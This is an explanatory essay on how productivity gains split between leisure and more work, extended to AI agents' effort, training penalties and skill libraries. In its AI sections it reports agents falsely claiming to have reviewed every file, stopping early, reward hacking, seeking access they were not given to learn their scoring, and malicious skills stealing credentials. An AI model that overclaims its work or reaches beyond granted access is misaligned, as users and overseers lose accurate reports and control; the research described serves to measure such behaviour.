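A worker's yearly output equals hours worked times output per hour. If output per hour grows by 2.5% a year and hours fall by 0.26%, yearly output grows by about 2.24%. About a tenth of the improvement then goes to leisure and the rest to more output.

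Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, calculate the 0.26% figure from an older comparison of 18 countries. Their own long-run data suggest that hours fall somewhat faster, by 0.3 to 0.5% a year. At those rates, and with the same productivity growth, leisure's share would be 12 to 20%.

In their model, one number, ν (the Greek letter nu), determines how workers divide the gain between leisure and consumption. If output per hour is multiplied by γ, hours are multiplied by γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν). The comparison of 18 countries gives a ν of 0.107. At that value, someone on a 40-hour week whose output per hour doubles will work about 37 hours and consume 86% more. Someone who wanted only the old income would work 20 hours, and someone who cared nothing for leisure would still work 40.

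Higher hourly pay gives people a reason to work longer, because each hour of rest means giving up more income. But it also makes them richer, so they need the extra money less and have a reason to rest more. Boppart and Krusell find that the second effect is slightly stronger, so working hours fall slowly as pay rises. Neither effect would arise if people were only trying to do a fixed set of tasks with the least effort.

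Keynes expected people to take far more of the gain as rest than they have. British production workers averaged 47 hours a week in 1929. For their descendants to be four times better off on a 15-hour week, they would have to produce about 12.5 times as much per hour. To be eight times better off, they would have to produce about 25 times as much. In terms of growth rates, 35 to 45% of the productivity gain would have gone into shorter hours. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but greatly overestimated how much.

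Averages like these do not show what each worker wanted. In the United States, total hours per working-age adult have hardly fallen since 1950 because a larger share of adults took jobs, even as hours per worker fell. Some people also gained little from rising productivity. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that well-off people have taken most of the benefit since the 1980s. A worker whose pay has not risen cannot afford a shorter week, even if the work has become much more productive.

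### More washing, more driving

Paid hours leave out much of the work that household appliances were supposed to save. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported in *Time Spent in Housework*, an article in Scientific American, that American women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as such women had 50 years earlier. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan tried to explain this in her book *More Work for Mother* (1983) and summarised the argument in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in American Heritage.

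Laundry is Cowan's clearest case. Washing by hand meant carrying and heating the water, scrubbing each piece on a board, wringing it and hanging it up. By the 1950s an automatic machine could fill itself, wash the clothes and spin out most of the water. Yet the average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. Families had begun to wash more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. People also began to change both sheets each week, instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one.

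Cowan writes that by the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times the weight of laundry that her mother had. If this took her 6.2 hours a week, as laundry did in 1964, the time per kilogram had fallen by almost 90% since 1925, and she could have washed her mother's weekly load in about 37 minutes.

However, some of the extra washing had previously been done by paid workers. Many households, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry, and began doing it themselves when they bought a machine. Similarly, the vacuum cleaner arrived as servants became less common. In 1910 the United States had about one household servant for every 11 households, and by 1920 one for every 17. A woman whose maid had swept the carpets now vacuumed them herself, so she worked longer, although the household as a whole may have worked less.

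Cars also shifted work to housewives. Grocers, bakers and doctors used to come to the house, but as more families bought cars, these visits stopped and housewives made the trips instead. According to an expert quoted in American Heritage, women in 1974 spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

Later research contradicts the claim that housework never declined. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the original diaries behind Vanek's figures for the 1920s and early 1930s, many of which survive in the US National Archives. They compared these with recent diaries and found that women's cooking and cleaning time had kept falling, though more time spent on childcare and shopping partly offset the decline. They attribute most of the change to differences in behaviour, partly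 because of labour-saving technology, rather than to smaller families or more women having jobs.

Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated that women of prime working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men of the same ages did 13 hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. Averaged over the whole population, time spent on housework rose slightly.

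These results seem more reliable than Vanek's comparison, since they cover more people and, in Gershuny and Harms's case, use the original records. Women did get some rest from cooking and cleaning, or at least time for other things. But Cowan was right that a household's appliances are a poor guide to its hours of work. Most of the drudgery of laundry disappeared but the time it took did not, so the change greatly benefited someone who mainly wanted to avoid scrubbing but may not have helped someone who wanted more free time.

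### Rebound and Jevons's coal

In economics, the rebound is the part of a saving that people use up by doing more of an activity once it becomes cheaper. Suppose someone drives 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, or 800 litres a year. A new car that burns half as much would save 400 litres over the same distance. But driving is now cheaper, so the driver goes 12,500 kilometres and burns 500 litres. The actual saving is 300 litres, so the rebound is 100 of the expected 400 litres, or 25%. If the driver went more than 20,000 kilometres, the rebound would exceed 100% and the new car would use more petrol than the old one, which economists call backfire.

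The same calculation works for labour. The worker on a 40-hour week whose output per hour doubled could have saved 20 hours but saved about three, a rebound of roughly 86%. The laundry figures give a rebound of about 108%, although this includes washing that other people used to do.

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If owners had used Watt's engines only for the work that steam already did, they would have burned about half as much coal. But the more efficient engines were also worth running where coal was too expensive for older engines, such as at a mill far from a coal mine. If cheaper steam power led people to use more than twice as much of it, total coal consumption would rise.

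*The Energy Rebound Battle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says Jevons was right about steam engines. This is plausible, but the growth in coal use does not prove it. Britain's population, trade and iron production were also growing, and would have needed more coal even if engines had never improved. To measure the rebound, we have to estimate how much energy people would have used without the improvement, which nobody can observe directly.

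Estimates for a single activity are fairly modest. *The rebound effect in road transport*, which combines 76 studies, finds an average rebound of 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. At 32%, the driver in the example would eventually cover 13,200 kilometres a year and still save 272 litres.

A driver who saves money on petrol may spend it on a flight, and cheaper transport may help other industries to grow. In *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, Stern (2020) therefore includes these wider changes in energy use. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that economy-wide rebound may offset around half of the energy savings that efficiency would otherwise bring. They suspect that many forecasts of future energy use assume too little rebound.

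Estimates of the rebound vary widely. *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a review for DESNZ, the British energy department, found 17 relevant studies of energy efficiency in industry. Simulations in which prices adjust across the whole economy gave a rebound of 18 to 134%. Macroeconomic models based on statistical relationships gave 1 to 25%, and direct statistical analyses, many of them using data from individual firms, gave 20% to more than 200%. The review attributes most of the variation to the methods, which count different effects and make different assumptions. Stern's 2025 encyclopedia entry *The rebound effect* describes backfire as still disputed.

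Much of the argument from laziness depends on whether the rebound exceeds 100%, known as backfire, because only then does the saving itself increase total energy use. At 50%, people do more of the cheaper activity but use less energy than they would have without the improvement. Efficiency alone would then slow the growth of energy use, and the large increase in energy per person would need other causes. Backfire may happen with inventions as versatile as the steam engine without being typical of more efficient fridges or lorries.

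### Time saved by AI at work

Workers who save time with AI tools seem to put most of it into other work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Most said they used this time for other tasks, and fewer than one in ten said they took more breaks or leisure. The records showed no noticeable change in hours or pay.

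Danish employees who finish a report early usually stay at work until five o'clock, so the survey result is weak evidence of how much they would have liked to rest. The survey may also undercount rest, because people can ease off without thinking of it as a break, and they may not want to admit to slowing down.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, found some signs that workers rested more. The researchers gave a random selection of more than 7,000 office workers an AI assistant built into their usual software. After a few months, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside their regular hours. They found no sign that people took on more tasks or different ones. Evening email may be the work employees can most easily drop without asking anyone.

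Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye saw almost the opposite during an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. In a 2026 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, they report that people who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. Some attempted work that they would previously have left to a colleague. This was a single company, and technology workers may be unusually keen to try new tools. Still, it illustrates how saving effort can create work. When a task takes an hour instead of a week, employees may take it on even if they had never considered it part of their job.

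### Why people do more

Some of the extra work comes from wants that appear only once they are easy to satisfy. Probably few people in 1900 longed for a clean shirt every day as they longed for food. When washing became easy, daily clean shirts became ordinary, and anyone without one looked neglected. A household could no longer return to its old standard and rest in the time saved without some embarrassment.

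Keynes's relative needs are harder to satisfy because they depend on having more than other people. If two neighbours each work an extra hour to own the better car, both lose an hour and neither gains the advantage. Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park, whose work Huberman and Minns discuss, argue that people work longer where incomes are more unequal because they try to match what the rich consume. This would help explain why Americans kept working while Germans took holidays, but the two countries' politics and employment law also differed.

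Competition can prevent even a contented person from resting. Suppose that each potter in a village makes ten pots in a ten-hour day and sells them for 12 pence each, earning 120 pence. A better wheel doubles the number each can make in an hour. If they all went on making ten pots, they could stop after five hours. But one of them keeps working, makes twenty pots and sells them for 8 pence each, and the others have to match the price. To earn 120 pence again, a potter must make fifteen pots, which takes seven and a half hours with the new wheel and fifteen with the old one. Potters with the new wheel therefore keep only half of the five hours it could have saved them, and buyers gain from the lower price.

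The potters may all dislike work, and would all have preferred to stop after five hours, but their task stream grew because of what one competitor did. Industry seems to behave similarly on a larger scale. The review for DESNZ lists competition among the influences on rebound, and every energy efficiency study it covers linked higher efficiency to higher industrial output in the long run.

Population growth adds work even if no one wants more for themselves. If the number of people doubles while each person's work halves, the total stays the same. The world's population has roughly quadrupled since Keynes wrote, although it grew much less in the rich countries he had in mind. Boserup argued that in farming, a growing population can also mean more work for each person.

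None of these causes is a dislike of effort. A potter with no rivals, no new wants, no interest in the neighbours' possessions and no extra children to feed would buy the better wheel, make ten pots and go home at midday. The potter would also soon stop buying better wheels, because with only five hours of work a day left to reduce, few further improvements would be worth buying.

But the new wheel can make a weak desire enough to act on. Suppose a potter wants an eleventh pot enough to work 40 minutes for it. The pot would take an hour on the old wheel, so the potter would go home. The new wheel cuts that to half an hour, so the potter stays and makes it.

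## What counts as effort for an AI system

A language model, a program trained to produce text, has no muscles and doesn't tire as a human worker does. Its thousandth answer of the day is no harder for it to produce than its first. But running it still uses time, electricity and hardware, which someone has to pay for.

Many AI systems now work as agents, in which a language model runs in a loop: it takes an action such as opening a file, sees the result and continues. We can count an agent's work in steps or in tokens, the words and parts of words that the model reads and writes. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* uses a weighted sum of waiting time, tokens, calls to tools and files read in full. This sum is a sensible measure of waste for an observer, but an agent can reach a high total without having any reason to stop. For the argument from laziness, effort matters only if it affects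 what the agent does.

### Penalties and discounts in training

The most direct way to give a machine something like a dislike of effort is reinforcement learning. Developers let a system attempt a task many times, score each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They can subtract a fixed penalty for every step. If reaching the goal is worth R, each step costs p and the attempt takes T steps, the score is

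R − pT.

With R = 1 and p = 0.01, a ten-step route scores 0.90 and a thirty-step route 0.70, so training favours the shorter one.

Developers can also apply a discount factor d, this time to rewards instead of effort. A reward that arrives after T steps then counts as

d^T × R.

At d = 0.99, the ten-step route scores about 0.90 and the thirty-step route about 0.74. Discounting and the penalty differ more on long tasks. If the goal takes 150 steps to reach, the penalty lowers the score to −0.5, and a system that can give up immediately for a score of zero will learn to do that. With discounting, the score is still about 0.22, so finishing is better than giving up.

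Both penalties are numbers in a calculation that developers usually stop doing once training ends. The system's choices still reflect them because training has shaped its habits, whether or not it counts its steps.

The kind of laziness this produces depends on how much work each score covers. Suppose an agent could spend 20 steps writing a program that saves five steps on each of ten tasks. If one score covers all ten tasks, training favours writing the program because it saves 50 steps in total. If developers score each task separately, the 20 steps only lower the first task's score, so training discourages writing the program, however many tasks follow.

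### Short answers, budgets and cheaper models

Penalties on long answers work like step penalties, but depend on the length of the text instead of the number of steps. According to Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, models learned to write at length because the people who graded their answers tended to prefer longer ones, which looked more thorough (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). Long answers also cost more, so developers began to encourage concision. Singhal thinks that if developers push this too far, models start doing less than users asked. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar worry about users who want exhaustive answers. Shorter answers save the developer computation, but a user who needed the missing part has to ask again or do without.

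A budget caps the tokens, computation or tool calls an agent may use, which protects whoever pays for them. An agent that doesn't know the cap can't ration its work and gets cut off when it reaches it. Agents may also stop well before the cap. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents left tool calls unused, or stopped early after training on short tasks although they could have continued.

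Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose an effort level. A higher level makes the model do more "thinking", which is text it writes to work through a problem before acting. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, higher levels generally give better results but make users wait longer and use up their allowance faster. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, says that since February 2026 the model has by default decided for itself how long to think. This is perhaps the closest a current product comes to an agent choosing how hard to work.

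Developers also choose between models. If two models do equally well on a company's tests and one costs half as much to run, the company will probably release the cheaper one. The company pays the running costs, and neither model changes its behaviour in response to them. But if the company trains its next model in the same way as the one it released, habits that make a model cheaper to run can spread over several rounds of selection, just as wasteful tools may go out of use without any toolmaker calculating how much they waste.

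### Too much code and too little checking

In *The peril of laziness lost* (2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill argues that large language models (LLMs) are not lazy enough. He takes up Larry Wall's joke that laziness is a virtue in programmers. In Cantrill's view, good programmers work hard on a simple design because their time is limited and they don't want to spend it dealing with the consequences of a clumsy one. "Work costs nothing to an LLM", he writes, so an LLM has no such reason to keep a program simple and will go on adding code.

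Cantrill's example is a website by the investor Garry Tan, who had boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with AI. Another engineer examined the site and found that a single page load included a text editor, several sets of testing code and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file.

One website is weak evidence, especially when its maker was counting lines, but *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports unnecessary work under controlled conditions. In one test, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, was asked to fix bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to change nothing. It did unnecessary work in more than a third of cases. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference that could easily be chance.

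Another argument is that competition will favour models that cut corners. Suppose two models each check a hundred invoices. One reads them all in an hour, while the other reads only twenty, takes twelve minutes and produces an equally confident report. A developer who sees only the reports will keep the faster model. In Nolan's article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives the related explanation that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computation, for obvious economic reasons, and that this can conflict with what users have asked for.

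Competition can also discourage bad work, since customers may leave if they notice it. The argument is therefore strongest where work is hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt's experience fits this. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he writes that AIs seem to "barely try at all" on such tasks, though this is one researcher's impression.

Both arguments can be true, because skipping invoices saves computation on the present task, while tidy code mostly saves work for whoever changes the program later. A developer comparing two models will notice the first saving and probably miss the second. This could lead to a model that writes too much code and doesn't read enough of the material it is given. But Cantrill goes too far in saying that language models inherently lack laziness. If developers scored an agent on a year's worth of changes to one program and penalised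 every step, training would favour code that was easy to change.

### The audit of Claude Code

InfoQ (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, posted to GitHub an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. According to the audit, Claude had stopped thinking deeply and become lazy. The developer Ben Vanik posted a version of the text under the title *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explained that Claude had written it from his data.

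The sessions ran from 30 January to 1 April. In the first two weeks, Claude read files 6.6 times for every edit it made. By mid-March, this had fallen to 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Vanik also wrote a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?" and made Claude carry on. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then.

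The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so there was probably little or nothing to fire before then. All the data also came from one person's projects. Still, the fall in reading is hard to dismiss because it is large and comes from a simple count of actions.

The audit linked the decline to a change that hid the model's thinking from users. Cherny replied that that change affected only the display, and pointed to two others. On 9 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium.

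Anthropic later named the March change as one of three causes of users' complaints. High effort had sometimes made the program appear frozen, and medium effort had done only slightly worse in the company's tests. Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason for the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). It reversed the change on 7 April. The second cause was a bug, introduced on 26 March, that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The third was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep messages short. This instruction lowered the results of one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it four days after adding it.

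These causes explain only part of what the audit found. Nolan's article mentions the instruction meant to make Claude more concise, but Anthropic added it two weeks after the audit's data end. The bug overlaps with only the last week of the data. Claude was already down to 2.8 reads per edit by the week of 16 February, so most of the fall in reading came before the default changed. The new model, or its freedom to decide how long to think, seems a likelier explanation for that drop, although Vanik may also have been giving Claude different work.

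The February change was also the only one that let the model set its own effort level. Lowering the default in March was more like an employer allowing less time for each job than an employee working less hard.

Vanik's text argues that shallow thinking increased total computation because Claude had to correct the resulting mistakes. Vanik wrote about as many prompts in March as in February, but requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 to 119,341. Part of the rise came from running several times as many agents, and the text attributes a further eight- to sixteenfold increase to poor work. These figures look unreliable because Vanik wrote 5,608 prompts in February, and each should have needed at least one request. Many of that month's requests are probably missing. The mechanism is still plausible. An agent that skips ten minutes of reading and then spends an hour fixing the errors this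 causes does more work in total.

### Unread files and confident reports

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to go through one by one. Claude reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

The previous example is a second-hand anecdote, but Smyth and colleagues found similar behaviour in a large experiment. They gave 12 models review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws, and repeated each job 20 times, for 1,140 runs in total. Each model could take in all the files for a job at once, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the planted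 defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

The researchers used large, complicated collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of 4,788 real coding sessions from a public dataset. That figure counts only flagrant or consequential cases, and milder ones are presumably more common.

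Smyth and colleagues suggest that as a task becomes harder or more tedious, doing it takes more work, while claiming to have done it still takes little. Bengio describes similar laziness as reward hacking, in which a model takes the easiest way to a goal even if that breaks the user's rules.

When a grader cannot tell a true report from a false one, an agent has no reason to read all 80 files, but it has no reason to skip any either unless reading has some drawback. The skipping therefore suggests some pressure towards less work, perhaps from penalties on length or training on short tasks, although the agents may also be imitating people who skim. Smyth and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

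The pressure, whatever it is, is not a general aversion to work. Agents also edit code that needs no change, and in July 2026 agents under evaluation worked hard to gain access they had not been given, partly to learn how they were being scored.

The agents that skipped files or stopped early showed short-sighted laziness at most. Opening 11 files instead of 80 saves work only until the user notices and asks for the other 69, and it doesn't make the next batch easier. An agent that minimised effort over time might have done extra work at the start, such as writing a reusable program to check the files.

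## How language-model agents write and store tools

Many agents can already write a program during one task and reuse it in later ones. They have to store the program because a language model normally starts each task with no memory of previous ones. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new.

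A skill library is a store of programs or written procedures that an agent keeps and reuses. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as having four parts: a condition for when to use it, the procedure itself, a rule for when to stop, and a name and list of inputs that let the agent call it. Unlike a plan, a skill lasts beyond the task that produced it. By the break-even rule, writing a skill reduces total effort only if it saves more effort on later tasks than it took to write.

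### One spreadsheet, month after month

Suppose an agent has to clean a sales spreadsheet that a company's shops fill in every month. Some shops write dates with the day first and others with the month first. Some sales appear twice, and some prices are stored as text instead of numbers, so the spreadsheet can't sum them.

In January the agent has no skill to use. It opens the file, finds the problems one by one, writes a few lines of code for each and corrects its errors, while the system records every action and result. Most designs make skills only from successful runs, so the system needs a way to check whether the cleaned file is right. In a benchmark, a program can compare the file with a known answer. An office may have no known answer, so the system may use another language model to check the file. That model could miss a mistake, which the agent would then repeat every month.

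The model then has to turn the record of January's work into something that will also help in February. *MIND-Skill* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. An instruction to delete rows 14 and 201 is too specific, because February's duplicates will be elsewhere. An instruction to remove all errors is too vague to add anything to the original request. A useful instruction falls between these and records something the model could hardly have known without doing the job, such as that duplicate sales share a receipt number. The model might put this into a program, clean_sales, that takes the file name as input.

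The agent then tests clean_sales, for example by running it on January's original file and comparing the result with the one it produced step by step. Last December's file would be a stricter test, because a program that works only on January's file would pass the first one. If the program passes, the system stores it with a short description, such as "combines monthly shop sales, corrects dates and removes duplicates".

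In February, someone asks the agent to tidy up the latest takings. Some systems find the right skill using embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the system can compare the request with every stored description and retrieve the closest few, even if they share no words with the request. The agent picks clean_sales and runs it, replacing perhaps twenty steps with one.

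Suppose an agent has stored a program that cleans monthly sales files, and in March it fails because a new shop reports its prices in euros. The agent can convert only March's prices, which is quicker, or add the conversion to the stored program, which also helps in April. By the end of the year, the agent's library might contain three programs that clean sales files. Near-duplicates make it harder to choose the right program, so some systems merge them and delete programs that often fail or go unused.

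### Voyager and LATM

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents an early skill library for an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. One part of the system proposes the next task, with instructions to discover "as many diverse things as possible". OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a program for the task, such as crafting a stone shovel. The system runs the program in the game and returns any problems, for example that the player needs two more planks. Another instance of GPT-4 checks whether the program has achieved the task. If it has, the system adds the program to the library. After four failed rounds, it asks for a different task. For each new task, the system retrieves the five programs with the most relevant descriptions, and GPT-4 can use them in a larger program.

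Voyager accumulates tools and materials much as the argument from laziness would predict, but for a different reason. It is told to seek variety, so it keeps taking on new tasks, and its designers set it to store every program that passes the check. An agent that only wanted to do the tasks it was given with little effort would have no reason to look for diamonds.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes LATM, a system that aims to cut costs by having an expensive model make a tool once and a cheaper model use it many times. For a test puzzle that gives clues about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every possible order and keeps the one that fits the clues. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then only had to translate each new puzzle into a form the function accepts.

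To make a tool, GPT-4 studies three solved examples and writes a function, then tries it on three more. If a trial fails, GPT-4 corrects how the test calls the function but does not change the function. The successful calls then serve as examples for the cheaper model.

A third model, the dispatcher, checks whether an existing tool suits each incoming request. If none does, the expensive model can answer directly, and the system saves the request until it has enough similar ones to make a tool. This resembles the ski-rental rule, because the system pays the higher price several times before investing. But it makes the tool once it has enough examples to write from, whether or not the tool would have paid for itself by then. When a cheaper model takes over the puzzles, the saving goes to whoever runs the system, and GPT-4 gains nothing.

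### Routines for using websites

Using websites involves repeating routines such as searching for a product. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model judges each finished task. If it approves, the system extracts short written routines and replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product. Routines can build on each other. After learning to find a place on a map by name, the agent used those steps as the start of a routine for finding the place's postcode. But the routines are written advice, so the agent still has to make every click itself.

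Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, turned such routines into programs, so that one call can replace several clicks. Their system, Agent Skill Induction, also tests each program before storing it. In one example, the agent had searched a shop's reviews for the word "satisfied" and reported the answer, 2. To test two new programs, the system replaced the matching clicks with calls to them. It also deleted the final step of reporting 2, because that step would have given the right answer even if the programs had done nothing. The agent then had to finish the task from the point the programs had reached. The system keeps a program only if the task succeeds, the agent has called at least one new program, and every call has changed something on the website.

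Wang and colleagues could have run a simpler test by giving the agent the same task again with the new programs available. They rejected this option because the agent did not always use the programs, which they attribute to the large number of possible action sequences. An agent that cared about saving steps would have had good reason to try the programs, although it may have failed to recognise where they applied.

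### Skills as folders

In 2025 Anthropic published Agent Skills, a common format for skills. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several coding agents from different developers can now read it. Each skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, with a name and description followed by instructions. The folder may also hold programs and reference documents. A folder for the monthly spreadsheet might contain the instructions, the clean_sales program and a list of the date formats each shop uses.

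The agent loads a skill in stages. At first it sees only each available skill's name and description. If a skill looks useful, the agent reads its instructions, and it opens the skill's other files only when it needs them. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) estimates that the names and descriptions of 100 skills take up 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, whereas the full instructions would take about 500,000. But the agent may not open a good skill if its description is vague.

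The folders are easy to copy, so an agent can also use skills that someone else made. This saves the work of writing them, but somebody still has to check them. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace and stole login details and cryptocurrency wallets.

ByteDance's MUSE-Autoskill lets an agent write and maintain such folders itself. When the agent judges its existing skills insufficient, it can call a built-in skill named skill_create and specify what a new skill should do. The system then writes the SKILL.md file and any programs and tests. A skill that comes with tests must pass them before it enters the library. The agent also keeps notes on each skill, such as quirks in the files the skill handles, and reads them when it next uses that skill. It can merge overlapping skills and remove those that keep failing or that it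 no longer uses.

One skill that MUSE-Autoskill made, similar to the spreadsheet example, explains how to fill in a workbook with weighted averages without disturbing the formatting. It names a suitable Python library, lists the formulas and instructs the agent to recalculate the results from the source data before finishing.

The testing is less thorough than the design suggests. Of the 50 skill folders that Lin and colleagues examined, 90% contained only a SKILL.md file and 8% included tests. For most of the folders without tests, the system had to rely on weaker checks such as trial runs. One skill, for controlling a simulated heating system, preserved a calibration routine that had worked once but was unreliable when the agent repeated the task.

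In principle, the model decides when to make a skill. In the main tests of skill creation, however, the agent first attempted each task without skills, and the researchers then started skill creation for every task where the attempt left a usable record. These tests can show how well the agent writes skills, but not whether it would have chosen to write them.

### Storing whole agents

*LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) stores specialised sub-agents in its library instead of single programs. Each sub-agent is a language model with its own role, permitted tools, stopping rule and method for checking its result. A coordinating agent splits a task into parts and searches the library for a sub-agent to handle each one.

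For the spreadsheet, one sub-agent might correct dates and another remove duplicates. The date agent could investigate a format it had never seen, which the clean_sales program could not. But it would have to reason through the dates again every month. Reusing the agent mainly saves the coordinator from having to specify the job again.

The coordinator creates a new sub-agent if nothing in the library fits, if reused ones keep failing in the same way, or if the task seems to need a new skill. The new sub-agent enters the library only if its work passes a check and it differs enough from those already there. The system periodically merges similar sub-agents, which in one run reduced the library from 123 to about 80. It also removes sub-agents that are rarely useful or fail later checks.

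Wu and colleagues write the system's aim as maximising

Σ(success + λ × quality) − ρ × (number of stored sub-agents),

where the sum runs over all tasks, and λ and ρ are weights. A new sub-agent is therefore worth storing if it raises total success and weighted quality by more than ρ. This resembles the break-even rule, but the formula contains no term for steps or tokens. A sub-agent that did the same work equally well in half the steps would gain nothing. The formula also describes what the designers want, since the main system's model has fixed weights and receives no training on this score.

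### Improving skills repeatedly

Skill∞, also from October 2026, starts with a skill that identifies a task but gives only general advice. A task agent attempts the task with this skill available. An optimising agent reads the record of the attempt, works out what went wrong and writes one or two revised versions of the skill. The system scores them, and a separate reviewer rejects any version that is unusable, that makes no real change or that the task agent never opened. The optimising agent then chooses a version to improve further, or stops. In the main experiments, it could write at most four versions of each skill.

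One task was to export the parts of a three-dimensional scene. The individual parts came out correctly, but the combined ones were in the wrong positions. The optimising agent traced the error to how the task agent had grouped and positioned the parts, and added a program that did both correctly.

The optimising agent's instructions are also a skill, which the system can improve by the same procedure. It scores the instructions by how much they help other skills to improve. If a skill's score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the instructions score 0.5. While revising its own instructions, the agent found that it had twice accepted new versions of a skill that had not fixed the failure they targeted. It added a rule that a version scoring no better than its predecessor can be accepted only with evidence of progress on that failure. The agent selected 83% of such tied versions under the original instructions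 and 54% under the revised ones.

This process does not necessarily show a strong drive to invest in better tools, because it starts with an outside request to optimise a particular skill, and the scores depend on how well the agent does the task, not on how little work it takes. The original instructions do encourage some labour-saving habits. They ask the optimising agent to note avoidable detours, and to supply a program if the task agent keeps rewriting a procedure that code could perform. But the researchers wrote those instructions, so they are poor evidence of what the model itself wants.

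### What starts the tool-making

Developers can also train a model to make tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SMITH, a system that does this with reinforcement learning. In half of the training tasks, the model writes a tool from four solved examples. Its reward depends partly on how many of 16 new questions a recent copy of the model can answer with the tool. In the other half, the model uses a tool to answer a question, and the reward for a correct answer falls from 1.76 if it takes one turn to 0.6 if it takes five, the maximum allowed.

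This penalty gives the model something like a reason to save effort, but little reason to do extra work on one question to save work on later ones, because each score for using a tool covers only one question. The developers also decide when the model has to write a tool.

| System | What starts a new tool or skill | What the designers are aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | A rule to store every program that passes its check | New discoveries |
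| LATM | A rule to make a tool after enough similar requests | Lower running costs |
| Agent Workflow Memory and Agent Skill Induction | A rule that applies after each apparent success | More successful tasks in fewer steps |
| MUSE-Autoskill | The model's judgement, or the researchers in the main tests | Better results on later tasks |
| LAGO | A rule that relies on the model to judge whether a stored sub-agent fits | More solved tasks and a small library |
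| Skill∞ | An outside request to improve a skill | Higher task scores |
| SMITH | Training tasks that the developers assign | Correct answers in few turns |

The model's own judgement matters most in MUSE-Autoskill and LAGO, but there it judges whether the library already contains something suitable, not whether a new skill would save more effort than it takes to make. If the company with the monthly spreadsheet were about to close, LAGO would still store a new sub-agent after cleaning the final file, as long as the sub-agent worked and was different enough from the others.

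An agent might also write a program without any such rule because it is imitating human programmers, whose code is part of its training data. The evidence that an agent wanted to save effort would be better if it wrote clean_sales when it expected eleven more spreadsheets, but cleaned the last one without writing a reusable program.

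## Whether self-made tools save agents work

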